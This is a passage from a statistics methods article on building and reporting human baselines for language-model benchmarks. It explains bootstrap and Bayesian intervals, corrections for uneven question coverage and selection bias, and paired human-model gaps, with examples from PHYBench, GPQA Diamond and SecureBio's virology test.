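The figure therefore fits resampling single answers. It would also fit resampling students if they hardly differed in ability. As calculated earlier from the design effect, an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would give a standard error of about 2.6 points, and 0.2 would give about 3.0. The standard error would round to 2.1 only if the correlation were under about 0.02. But a standard error estimated from 81 people is itself uncertain by about 8%, so a true value of 2.3 could easily have come out as 2.1, though 2.6 probably wouldn't have.

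The EED figure is weak evidence that Qiu and colleagues resampled students rather than single answers. No wrong answer can score more than 60, and if every correct answer scored 100, the wrong ones averaged about 22. Within those limits, resampling single answers gives a standard error between 1.60 and 1.77. That would round to the published 1.8 only if nearly every wrong answer scored either 0 or just under 60. Resampling students who differed slightly would produce both 2.1 and 1.8 without that unusual pattern of scores.

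The spread of the scores also suggests that the students differed little in ability. The table shows what to expect if each student answered seven random questions and true ability followed a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Intraclass correlation | Students with two or fewer correct | Students with six or seven correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 26% |
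| 0.2 | 19% | 32% |

Fewer than 10% of the actual students got two or fewer right, and their upper quartile was 71.4%, or five out of seven. If the correlation were 0.2, about a third of the students would have got at least six right, and the upper quartile would probably have been 86%. So 0.2 looks unlikely, and 0.1 is possible. That probably puts the standard error for other students of the same kind between 2.1 and 2.6 points. But if the organisers balanced the difficulty of each student's eight problems, the students' scores would make them look more alike than they were.

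Researchers can avoid this guesswork by stating in a sentence what their intervals cover. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, tested models on 300 olympiad-style astronomy questions, 204 of them without images. They state that their bootstrap intervals cover only the variation from resampling questions, because each model answered each question once. The intervals therefore leave out the variation between repeated runs of a model.

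Their intervals also leave out the choice of marker, which mattered more for some models. When they replaced GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the marker, GPT-OSS 20B's score rose from 32.8% to 48.8%. With 204 questions, a 95% interval for that model extends at most about 6.5 points either side. The bootstrap can include such a change only if the researchers also vary the marker, so intervals for a human baseline with a single marker leave it out too.

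### What 10,000 resamples buy

A bootstrap standard error varies between runs because each run draws different resamples. This variation is about 1/√(2r) of the standard error, where r is the number of resamples.

| Resamples | Simulation error in a standard error of 2.05 points |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and more when a result is borderline. Efron's advice in the 1990s was about 200 for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval, but Hesterberg notes that computers were slow then. The ends of an interval need more resamples than the standard error because few resamples fall in the tails. Hesterberg calculates that about 15,000 are needed to be fairly sure that a tail meant to hold 2.5% of the resamples holds between 2.25% and 2.75%. Qiu and colleagues used 1,000 for the models, which is enough for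 a standard error.

Running 10,000 resamples makes the simulation error small, but it doesn't make up for having too few participants. In the six-person example, there are only 6⁶ = 46,656 ways to draw six people in order with replacement, so a computer can go through them all and remove the simulation error. The standard error is still 9.7 before correction, and another six people could easily have given 7 or 13.

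### From resamples to an interval

The simplest way to turn the resamples into a 95% confidence interval is the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled scores. It can't extend below 0% or above 100%, and it can be longer on one side of the measured score when the resampled scores are skewed.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same resamples but moves the two cut-offs. If far more or less than half of the resampled scores fall below the observed score, it shifts both cut-offs to compensate. A further adjustment, the "acceleration", allows for a standard error that changes with the score.

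A t-based interval is the observed score plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier from the t-distribution, which is 1.99 for 81 people and 2.57 for six. Hesterberg also describes an expanded percentile interval, which moves the percentile cut-offs outwards until the interval is about as wide as the t-based one. For six people, the cut-offs move from 2.5% to about 0.24% at each end.

| Interval for the six-person example, resampling participants | From | To |
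|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| BCa | About 37.5% | About 75.0% |
| Expanded percentile | 31% | 81% |
| t-based, with small-sample correction | 29% | 83% |

The BCa interval is essentially the same as the percentile interval here, because BCa corrects for skew and the six scores happen to be symmetrical around their mean. With only six people, both intervals are too narrow. The t-based interval is about 45% wider and is the best choice of the four for this example. With PHYBench's 81 people, the percentile interval is only about 2% narrower than the t-based one, so the choice of interval hardly matters.

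The bootstrap-t, a more elaborate method, takes the difference between each resample's score and the observed score and divides it by that resample's own standard error. It then uses the spread of these ratios in place of the standard t-distribution, which allows for both lopsidedness and small samples. With six people, it can be erratic. In 130 of the 46,656 possible draws, everyone drawn has the same score, so the standard error is zero and the ratio is infinite.

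All these intervals are for a mean, and the bootstrap is less reliable for some other human scores that researchers report. Hesterberg warns that it works poorly for medians and other quantiles in small samples, because the result depends on a few people near the middle or the cut-off, and that it fails altogether for a maximum. In the six-person example, the highest individual score is 87.5%. About two thirds of the resamples include that person and give a maximum of exactly 87.5%. No resample can give more, although another group of six could well include someone better.

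### Too few participants, or scores near 0 and 100%

With fewer than about 20 participants, percentile intervals are clearly too narrow. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean this often:

| Participants | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 6 | 87% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 81 | 94% to 95% |

The bootstrap can do worse on real data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026), a statistician who isn't on the PHYBench team, tested it on a model's answers to school mathematics questions. The questions were variants of a limited number of templates, and the bootstrap resampled whole templates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 97% of trials with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On programming tasks grouped by software project, coverage was 53% with two projects and zero with one, because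 resampling a single project always returns the same project. These results are for templates and projects rather than people, and variants of a template resemble each other much more than one expert's answers probably do. But the mathematics results are close to those in the table above.

Economists met the same problem earlier. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, report that standard tests give significant results too often when the data have only five to thirty groups. They propose forms of the bootstrap-t that resample whole groups.

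Another remedy is to borrow an estimate of the intraclass correlation from other data. Qiu estimated it from a separate pilot and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt accuracy, even with ten templates. A team with six experts could do the same with a correlation from an earlier, larger baseline. In the six-person example, the standard error would be 9.3 points with a correlation of 0.1 and 11.1 points with a correlation of 0.2. The borrowed value has to come from similar people and questions, which will often be hard to find.

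Scores near 0 or 100% cause a separate problem. If all eight answers are correct, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) likewise gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that both methods also do badly in less extreme cases. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using a bell curve for averages of large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 tests for each accuracy and test size. With 100 questions, normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They contained it less often with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals did no better.

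For independent answers, they recommend the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For eight correct answers out of eight, this interval runs from 68% to 100%. The experts got 9 out of 102 SciPredict chemistry questions right. For that score, it runs from 4.7% to 15.9%, while the normal interval runs from 3.3% to 14.3%. Both intervals include the 10% to 13% accuracy that partial guessing would achieve.

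Miller's advice is for tests with many questions, while Bowyer and colleagues' critique concerns tests with fewer than a few hundred, so they disagree less than they appear to. For 559 answers, 61.9% of them correct, the Wilson interval is 57.8% to 65.8% and the normal interval is 57.9% to 65.9%. But both intervals assume that the answers are independent, so neither solves the problem of having few participants.

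### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Researchers can instead describe the people and questions with a statistical model and estimate everything at once. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each person has an ability, and the abilities come from a common distribution whose centre and spread the model also estimates. Questions can have difficulties in the same way. A common form is

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + a + b

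where p is the chance that a given person solves a given question, μ is the overall level, a is the person's departure from it and b the question's. The researchers also specify a prior, which states how plausible each value was before the test. The result is a posterior, the range of values that remain plausible after it. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

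Such a model partially pools the experts' results. In the six-person example, a simple estimate of the intraclass correlation is 0.16, which moves each person's estimated ability about 40% of the way from their raw score to the group mean. The best expert's estimate falls from 88% to 75% and the weakest's rises from 25% to 38%, because eight answers are weak evidence that anyone is so far from the rest. This is more sensible than either giving everyone the group mean or using the raw scores from six short tests.

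*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts Miller's approach, which corrects the variance for grouping but doesn't model the groups, with HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical models to language model evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that hierarchical models suit sparse, nested data, where the usual assumptions of large samples and equal variances often fail. It presents a program that stops collecting answers once the credible interval is narrow enough. A similar rule could determine when to stop recruiting participants.

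Bowyer and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which each group of questions has its own accuracy drawn from a beta distribution. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage for grouped questions at every sample size. The test favoured this method because they generated the data from the same model they then fitted. In other tests with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

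Their code would need a different prior for a human baseline. The current prior assumes very strong grouping, with less than a 2% chance that the intraclass correlation is below 0.2, but the PHYBench scores suggest that it is. With 81 participants the data would largely override this prior, but with six the prior would widen the interval considerably. A prior can also make an interval too narrow. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks (2025)* gives an example where a bootstrap interval missed a real difference between two models, and proposes reducing the noise with a hierarchical model that uses prior information about the tasks. The gain depends on that information being right. Researchers with few participants should fit the model with two or three reasonable priors and report how much the interval changes.

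Researchers also need to calculate mean accuracy from the fitted model, because μ describes only an average person on an average question. If μ is 1 and the people and questions together have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the model's scale, the average person solves the average question 73% of the time, but mean accuracy is about 68%. To get the mean accuracy for new people and new questions, they need to simulate many of both from the model and average the results. For a claim about a fixed set of questions, they simulate only new people and keep the estimated difficulties. Those difficulties would depend heavily on the prior in a table like PHYBench's, which has only one answer to most questions.

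## Correcting for uneven coverage of the questions

A bootstrap interval shows how much an average would vary between repeated studies, but not whether that average is the right one to report. When participants answer different questions, researchers can average the same marks in several ways, and the results may differ by more than the width of the interval.

### Three averages from one coverage table

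In this invented coverage table, three participants answered some of five questions. A dash means that the participant didn't answer.

| Participant | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 100% |
| C | 1 | – | 0 | – | – | 50% |
| Share correct | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | |

| What counts equally | Calculation | Result | Estimand it serves |
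|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 6 correct out of 9 | 66.7% | Accuracy on whatever mix of people and questions the study produced |
| Each participant | (60 + 100 + 50)/3 | 70% | Mean score of people who each take a set like the ones handed out |
| Each question | (100 + 100 + 50 + 0 + 0)/5 | 50% | Mean accuracy over this benchmark's questions |

Testers usually count each question equally when they score a language model, so the 50% is the natural figure to compare with that score. But A gave the only answers to Q4 and Q5, and at most two other people answered each of the other three questions, so A's marks carry two thirds of the weight. An estimand such as "the mean accuracy of all medallists over all 500 questions" gives equal weight to people and to questions. If everyone answers every question, all three averages are the same. If the organisers assign questions at random and everyone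 answers a similar number, the averages differ only by chance, and counting each answer equally usually gives the most precise estimate.

Qiu and colleagues don't specify which average they used for PHYBench. The published 61.9% is weak evidence that they averaged over answers. It matches 346 correct answers out of 559, but more than half of all percentages with one decimal place match some whole number out of 559. Counting each student equally would give nearly the same figure, because most students must have had seven or eight valid answers.

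### When easy questions get most of the answers

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard. People give 400 answers to easy questions and get 72% right, and they give 159 answers to hard questions and get 40% right. Their pooled score is (400 × 72% + 159 × 40%)/559 = 62.9%. But 72% of the answers were to easy questions, which make up only 50% of the benchmark. Weighting the two halves equally gives a human score of (72% + 40%)/2 = 56%.

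With the pooled score, a language model that scores 40% on the full benchmark seems to trail people by 22.9 points. With the weighted score, the gap is 16 points. The 6.9-point difference comes from which questions people answered.

With 559 independent answers, a 95% interval around the pooled score would run from about 59% to 67%. It would exclude the 56%, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

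### Comparing people and models on the same questions

The simplest correction is to score the language models only on questions that people answered. Each question must also have the same weight in the human and model scores. If three people answered a question, researchers should either count the model's mark on it three times or average the three human marks before combining questions.

Suppose the language model in the example gets 60% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, which gives it 40% overall.

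| | Easy | Hard | Mix that people answered | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 40% | 62.9% | 56% |
| Language model | 60% | 20% | 48.6% | 40% |
| Gap, in points | 12 | 20 | 14.3 | 16 |

The gaps of 14.3 and 16 are both fair because each compares people and the model on the same mix of questions. The 14.3 gap comes from a mix of mostly easy questions, so quoting it for the full benchmark assumes that the gap is similar on easy and hard questions. The original gap of 22.9 compares people's score on one mix with the model's score on another.

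Qiu and colleagues compared the students' score of 61.9%, which may cover only about two thirds of the 500 questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36.9% on all 500. They could use existing records to rescore Gemini on only the students' questions. If the questions were assigned at random, Gemini's score would typically change by two points or less, which is small compared with the 25-point gap. A larger change would suggest that the students' questions were not typical of the full set.

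Organisers can also choose the common questions in advance. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), researchers at OpenAI had 12 experts with doctorates answer 52 questions on laboratory troubleshooting, one for each protocol, and then tested their models on the same questions. They used the 80th percentile of the experts' scores as the baseline. With only 12 experts, that baseline depends on two or three high scorers.

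### The Virology Capabilities Test

Specialists who each know a different part of a field can't usefully all answer the same questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), built by the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, therefore compares models with each expert separately.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the design. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions about problems in laboratory work. After review, editing and tests on non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 with an image. SecureBio then asked expert virologists to answer sets of questions tailored to their declared areas of expertise. It scored each language model on each expert's set and counted how many experts the model beat.

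| Language model | Accuracy on the whole test | Experts beaten |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% |

The experts averaged 22.1% on their own sets of questions. This isn't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because o3 answered every question and the experts answered the ones they knew best. The 94% figure avoids this problem because it compares each expert with o3 on the same questions, so nobody had to estimate how hard each set was. The result supports a claim about specialists working within their own specialities, which is a demanding baseline for a model that has to cover the whole field.

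Counting experts loses precision because a person who answered five questions counts as much as one who answered fifty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.5 times as high as the average expert, yet a quarter of the experts did at least as well on their own sets. Some of those experts were probably better virologists than the rest, and some may have been lucky on short sets.

In an extreme case from April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology, a benchmark of open-ended questions about rare knowledge. The model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Someone with an even chance of answering each question correctly would get both right a quarter of the time. Setting a minimum number of questions per expert in advance would exclude such results.

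On the virology test, the GPT-5.5 version scored 52.0% and beat every expert who took part. SecureBio had seen that only once before, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI company Reflection in November, uses a newer edition of the test, from July 2026, with 279 questions. On the 107 questions that need no image, experts scored 21.1%, and GLM-5.2, the best of 13 open-weight models, scored 56.4%. Reflection compares these averages without scoring each model on each expert's set of questions. GLM-5.2's higher score also doesn't mean it is better than GPT-5.5, because the edition changed and the questions with images are missing.

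### Weighting by topic and difficulty

Researchers who want a human score for the full benchmark can sort the questions into groups, find human accuracy in each group, and weight the groups by their share of the benchmark:

human score = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

Here W is a group's share of the benchmark's questions and p is human accuracy on that group. The example used this formula with two groups, each with W = 0.5, to get 56%. The same method works for groups of participants. If medallists are three fifths of the sample but one fifth of the target population, researchers can give the medallists' average a weight of 0.2.

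A model's score can depend on the topic of the questions as much as on their difficulty. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77.3% overall on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If a human baseline came mostly from chemists answering chemistry questions, the fair comparison would be with an o1 score close to 65%.

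Weighting assumes that, within each group, the questions people answered resemble the ones they didn't, and that similar people answered each group. Narrower groups make the first assumption more plausible but leave fewer answers per group. Six topics at three levels of difficulty give 18 groups, with about 31 answers each if 559 answers are spread evenly. A group with no answers has no p, so the researchers have to merge it with a neighbouring group.

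In the example, weighting raises the standard error only from about 2.0 to 2.2 points, assuming the answers are independent. That increase is worth accepting to remove a bias of nearly seven points. But if only 20 of the 559 answers were to hard questions, those 20 would still determine half the score, and the standard error would be 5.6 points.

Difficulty labels should not come from the human answers. If researchers call a question hard because the one person who tried it failed, human accuracy on "hard" questions will be zero by definition. They can avoid this by using ratings that the question writers give before the test. They could also use language models' scores, but questions that are hard for models may be easy for people, like the mug-counting tasks in the opening section.

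### The Rasch model

Weighting by difficulty doesn't help when stronger people answered the harder questions. Researchers then need to estimate ability and difficulty together, and the usual starting point is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

p = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

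If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. This is the same curve as in the hierarchical model described earlier, with difficulty subtracted instead of added.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer the same block of questions. Group X also answers an easy block, and group Y also answers a hard one. The figures in brackets are predictions for blocks that the group never saw.

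| | Easy block | Shared block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 80% | 50% | (30%) |
| Group Y | (90%) | 70% | 50% |

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the Rasch model, a difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question. On the shared block, Y's odds are 7/3 and X's are 1, so Y's odds should be 7/3 times X's on the other blocks too. Y's odds on the hard block are 1, so X's should be 3/7, which is a 30% chance of success. X's odds on the easy block are 4, so Y's should be 28/3, which is about a 90% chance.

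Weighting alone would put human accuracy on the hard block at 50%, because only the stronger group attempted it. The Rasch estimate for both groups together is 40%. A language model that scored 45% on those questions would therefore be below the human baseline if it were set by weighting, but above it if it were set by the Rasch estimate.

This shortcut treats everyone in a group as equally able and every question in a block as equally hard. In a real analysis, software finds the values for each participant's ability and each question's difficulty that make the observed marks most likely. It then predicts each empty cell of the coverage table and averages the completed table. Researchers can get a standard error by resampling participants and refitting the model each time.

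The Rasch model assumes that one number describes a person's ability on every question, which is doubtful for a benchmark with many topics. If it were fitted to the virologists' matched sets, it would predict how well each virologist does outside their speciality from how well they did within it, and the prediction would probably be too high. The model also assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises equally steeply with ability on every question, and that nobody gets a question right by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right. More flexible models relax these assumptions, but they need more answers per question.

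PHYBench has too few answers even for the basic version. When only one student attempted a question, its most likely difficulty is minus infinity if the student solved it and plus infinity if the student failed, so the answer contributes nothing to the estimate of the student's ability. The hierarchical model keeps the difficulties finite by giving them a common distribution, but with about one answer per question, the result would stay close to the ordinary average.

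### Unconnected blocks

The calculation for groups X and Y depended on the shared block, which served as the linking questions described earlier. Without it, adding the same number to the ability of everyone in X and to the difficulty of every question in their block would leave each θ − b unchanged. Every predicted chance of a correct answer would also stay the same, so the data could not determine which values are right, however much was collected.

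Researchers can check whether the table of answers is connected by linking any two participants who answered the same question. The table is connected if these links lead, directly or through other participants, from each participant to every other. Otherwise it splits into blocks with no questions in common, and abilities in different blocks are not comparable.

The plan that covers PHYBench's questions most evenly gives one answer to 441 questions and two to the other 59. Those 59 questions create at most 59 links between students, and connecting all 81 students takes at least 80, so the table would split into at least 22 separate blocks. Random assignment would leave about a third of the questions unanswered, but many others would have two or more answers, very probably enough to connect everyone. Even coverage is still better for estimating the mean, because when the assignment is random,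 links are only a safeguard.

A hierarchical model will produce an estimate from an unconnected table without warning, by assuming that the people in each block come from the same distribution of ability. This is reasonable if people were randomly assigned to blocks, but it is a guess if one block contains the biologists and another the physicists. Weighting relies on the same assumption. Comparing people and language models on the same questions doesn't require links between blocks, but it can't show how the biologists would have done on physics.

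### Questions skipped because they looked hard

None of these methods can correct for people who skip questions they expect to get wrong. Suppose the benchmark in the earlier example has 250 hard questions, and people attempted only the 100 that looked easiest. They solved 40% of those and would have solved 10% of the other 150, so their true accuracy on hard questions is (100 × 40% + 150 × 10%)/250 = 22%. With 72% on the easy half, the human score for the benchmark is 47%, which is 7 points above a language model that scores 40%, instead of 16.

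Weighting gives 56% here because it assumes the 100 attempted questions are typical of all 250. The Rasch model has a similar problem. It predicts a person's missing answers from their other answers, but people often skip a question for a good reason, such as not recognising the method it needs, and the coverage table doesn't record that reason.

Scoring the language model on the same questions doesn't fully correct for uneven coverage either. Suppose half of all medallists can solve a certain problem, and only those who see how to solve it hand in an answer. Human accuracy among the submitted answers might then be 90%, while the model has to attempt every question. Counting blanks as wrong prevents this mismatch, as long as the organisers record which questions each participant saw.

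Language models can also score higher by declining to answer some questions. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on a related test about human pathogens, but scored higher on the rest than the GPT-5.5 version, which refused almost nothing and scored 64.7%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that when refusals are excluded, models may be scored on different questions. The effect is small when a model rarely refuses. Beam refused 4.9% of the time on World Class Biology, and excluding those responses raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8%.

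### Choosing the questions after the human test

Coverage also becomes uneven when researchers drop questions after people have answered them. Removing a question because its wording is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong improves the benchmark. But participants tend to complain about questions they got wrong, and some of those questions are sound. Dropping the sound ones inflates the human score, because it removes failures but keeps answers that were right by luck.

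Suppose one participant answers each question, and every participant has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. Of 100 questions, people solve 60 and fail 40. If the researchers drop a quarter of the failed questions as "unclear", 90 remain and the human score is 60/90 = 67%. New participants would still score 60% on those 90 questions.

Collecting more answers per question reduces the luck but doesn't remove it. If four people each have an 80% chance on every question, and researchers keep only the questions that at least three of them solved, their expected accuracy on those questions is 87.5%. *Humanity's First Exam* used the same cut-off, so some of the rise in its human score from 80.3% to 90.8% may be luck. The rest is probably real, because the questions people failed were often harder or faulty, so a new group would also find the remaining ones easier.

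PHYBench has this problem because the same 81 students supplied both the baseline and the feedback that Qiu and colleagues used to cut 757 questions to 500. The 89 assignments missing from the published count put a rough limit on the effect. If all of them were failures on sound questions that were later dropped, the students' accuracy before the cut was 53.4%, so dropping questions raised it by at most about 8.5 points. Even at 53.4%, the students would be 16.5 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The real effect was probably much smaller, because some of the dropped questions must have been faulty.

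An earlier stage of the review may have helped the language models. Reviewers looked at answers from several models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and revised each question until the answers consistently reflected the intended meaning. That probably made the wording clearer for everyone, but the reviewers judged its clarity by the models' answers.

Organisers can avoid the bias by having one group screen the questions and another answer the final set. The screeners can't take the test again, because they would remember the questions. Using two groups makes the baseline less precise, but the loss is modest in this case. If 40 of the 81 students had screened the questions and the other 41 had answered the final set, the standard error would have risen from about 2.1 to 3.0 points.

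Removing questions that language models answer correctly also moves the gap in people's favour, but by lowering the models' scores instead of raising people's. OpenAI expects FrontierScience to be somewhat biased against its own models, because the question writers discarded some tasks that those models solved (*Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks*, 2025). A human baseline on the remaining questions would therefore look better against OpenAI's models than against equally skilled models from a competitor.

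### GPQA's four expert scores

GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by PhD-level experts, shows how much selection can matter. Its developers had each question tried by other experts in the same field, called validators, and by skilled people from other fields, who could use the web. They used the results to pick a subset called Diamond, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes as the 198 questions that both validators got right and most non-experts got wrong.

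The developers accepted a question for Diamond if both validators got it right, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Under this rule the validators couldn't have scored below 50%, whatever their ability, and if both had been required to be right, they would have scored 100%. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, puts their accuracy on Diamond at 81.3%. With two validators for each of the 198 questions, that matches 322 correct answers out of 396, so about 74 questions would have entered with one wrong answer. The non-experts couldn't have scored much above a third, since most of them had to fail each question, so Diamond exaggerates the difference between experts and non-experts.

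In 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Of the four scores below, only this one can serve as a human baseline for Diamond, because these experts had played no part in choosing the questions.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions | Main use |
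|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Validators | All those collected | Expert accuracy before selection |
| 74% | Validators, with mistakes they explained counted as correct | All those collected | Estimating how many questions are sound |
| 81.3% | Validators | Diamond | None as a baseline |
| Just under 70% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Human baseline for Diamond |

The validators' score on Diamond is about 11 points above the new experts' score. Selection is the obvious explanation, but the two groups may also have differed in skill, pay or time. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement how many experts took part or how it divided the questions among them. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%, which is above the new experts' score but below the validators', so whether it beat the experts depends on which score is used.

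GPQA and PHYBench are now historical benchmarks. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45% and states that the company no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and its description of the 198 questions gives expert accuracy as 65%. The gap between those two figures is 31 points, but it is about 26 points when the baseline is the accuracy of experts who answered the Diamond questions.

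## Reading the gap between people and models

The gap is the human score minus the model score on a stated set of questions, so a positive gap means people did better. Both scores contain chance error, so a reader needs an interval for the gap itself to judge whether it could be luck. Separate intervals for the two scores are a poor substitute.

### One interval for the difference

Researchers should first drop every question that either the experts or the model didn't answer. For each remaining question, they subtract the model's share of correct answers from the experts' share. The gap is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is calculated from their spread. The table shows this calculation for the invented grid of five physicists and an invented model that solves the first three questions.

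| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists (%) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Model (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Difference | 0 | −20 | −40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |

Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of √(8.8² + 15.3²), or about 18 points. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 26.7 points, so the paired standard error is 26.7/√10 = 8.5. The paired error is smaller because the physicists and the model both did well on the first few questions, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared variation.

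The formula that Miller gives for comparing two models also works for people and a model:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_h² + SE_m² − 2r × SE_h × SE_m)

SE_h and SE_m are the standard errors of the human and model scores, and r is the correlation between their results across the questions. If the same questions are hard for both, r is high and the standard error of the gap falls. If r is 0, pairing doesn't change it.

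The 8.5 points apply to these five physicists on other questions of the same kind. To make a claim about other physicists on these ten questions, researchers need to calculate the gap for each person. The model scored 30%, so the five personal gaps are 60, 20, 0, 0 and −10 points. Their mean is again 14, but the standard error is 12.5. With the multiplier of 2.78 for five people, the 95% interval runs from −21 to 49, so physicists in general could be well ahead of this model or well behind it. Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty from the comparison, but not the differences between people.

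When participants answer different questions, resampling participants can handle both, as long as the program pairs each person's marks with the model's marks on the same questions and computes the gap for each resample.

### Why overlap is a poor test

When two 95% intervals overlap, many readers conclude that the scores don't differ. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (2026) describes this as a common misreading in those fields.

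Suppose people score 67% and a model 60%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The 95% intervals are about 63% to 71% and 56% to 64%, so they overlap. But the standard error of the gap is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, and the interval for the gap is 1.5 to 12.5 points, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were off by their full margin in opposite directions. The intervals would therefore overlap unless the gap were at least 7.8 points, though a gap of 5.5 is enough to exclude zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) gives an example with unequal errors. The intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet if the true means were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large only 3% of the time.

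MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, measured how strict the overlap check is. In a typical run of their simulation, they drew two samples from the same population 10,000 times, and the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. The check therefore gives a false alarm about 0.5% of the time instead of the usual 5%, but it also misses many real differences. They found that checking 84% intervals, which extend about 1.4 standard errors either side of the estimate, comes close to the usual 5% test. Using 84% intervals suits independent scores with similar standard errors, so it doesn't work well when people and models answer the same questions.

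Checking whether the model's score lies inside the human interval ignores the error in the model's score, so it can suggest a difference that the data don't establish. If people score 60% with an interval of 56% to 64%, a model at 65% falls outside it. But if the model's score also has a standard error of 2 points, the gap is −5 ± 5.5 points, which could still be zero.

### What repeated attempts add

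A language model's answers to the same question vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over several attempts reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

In an example from Miller, a model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Compared with one attempt per question, averaging two reduces the variance of the model's score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If a claim is only about these questions, that remaining variance doesn't count, and enough attempts can remove nearly all of the error in the model's score.

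Averaging helps most when combined with pairing. Wang calculates how far apart two models' scores must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

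Repeated attempts improve a human baseline less than a model's score. As Wang points out, people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, so a second attempt by the same person isn't independent of the first. The random error in the human answers stays in the gap unless researchers recruit more people. On PHYBench, removing all the random error from Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would lower the standard error of the gap from 2.9 points to 2.1.

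### PHYBench's 25 points

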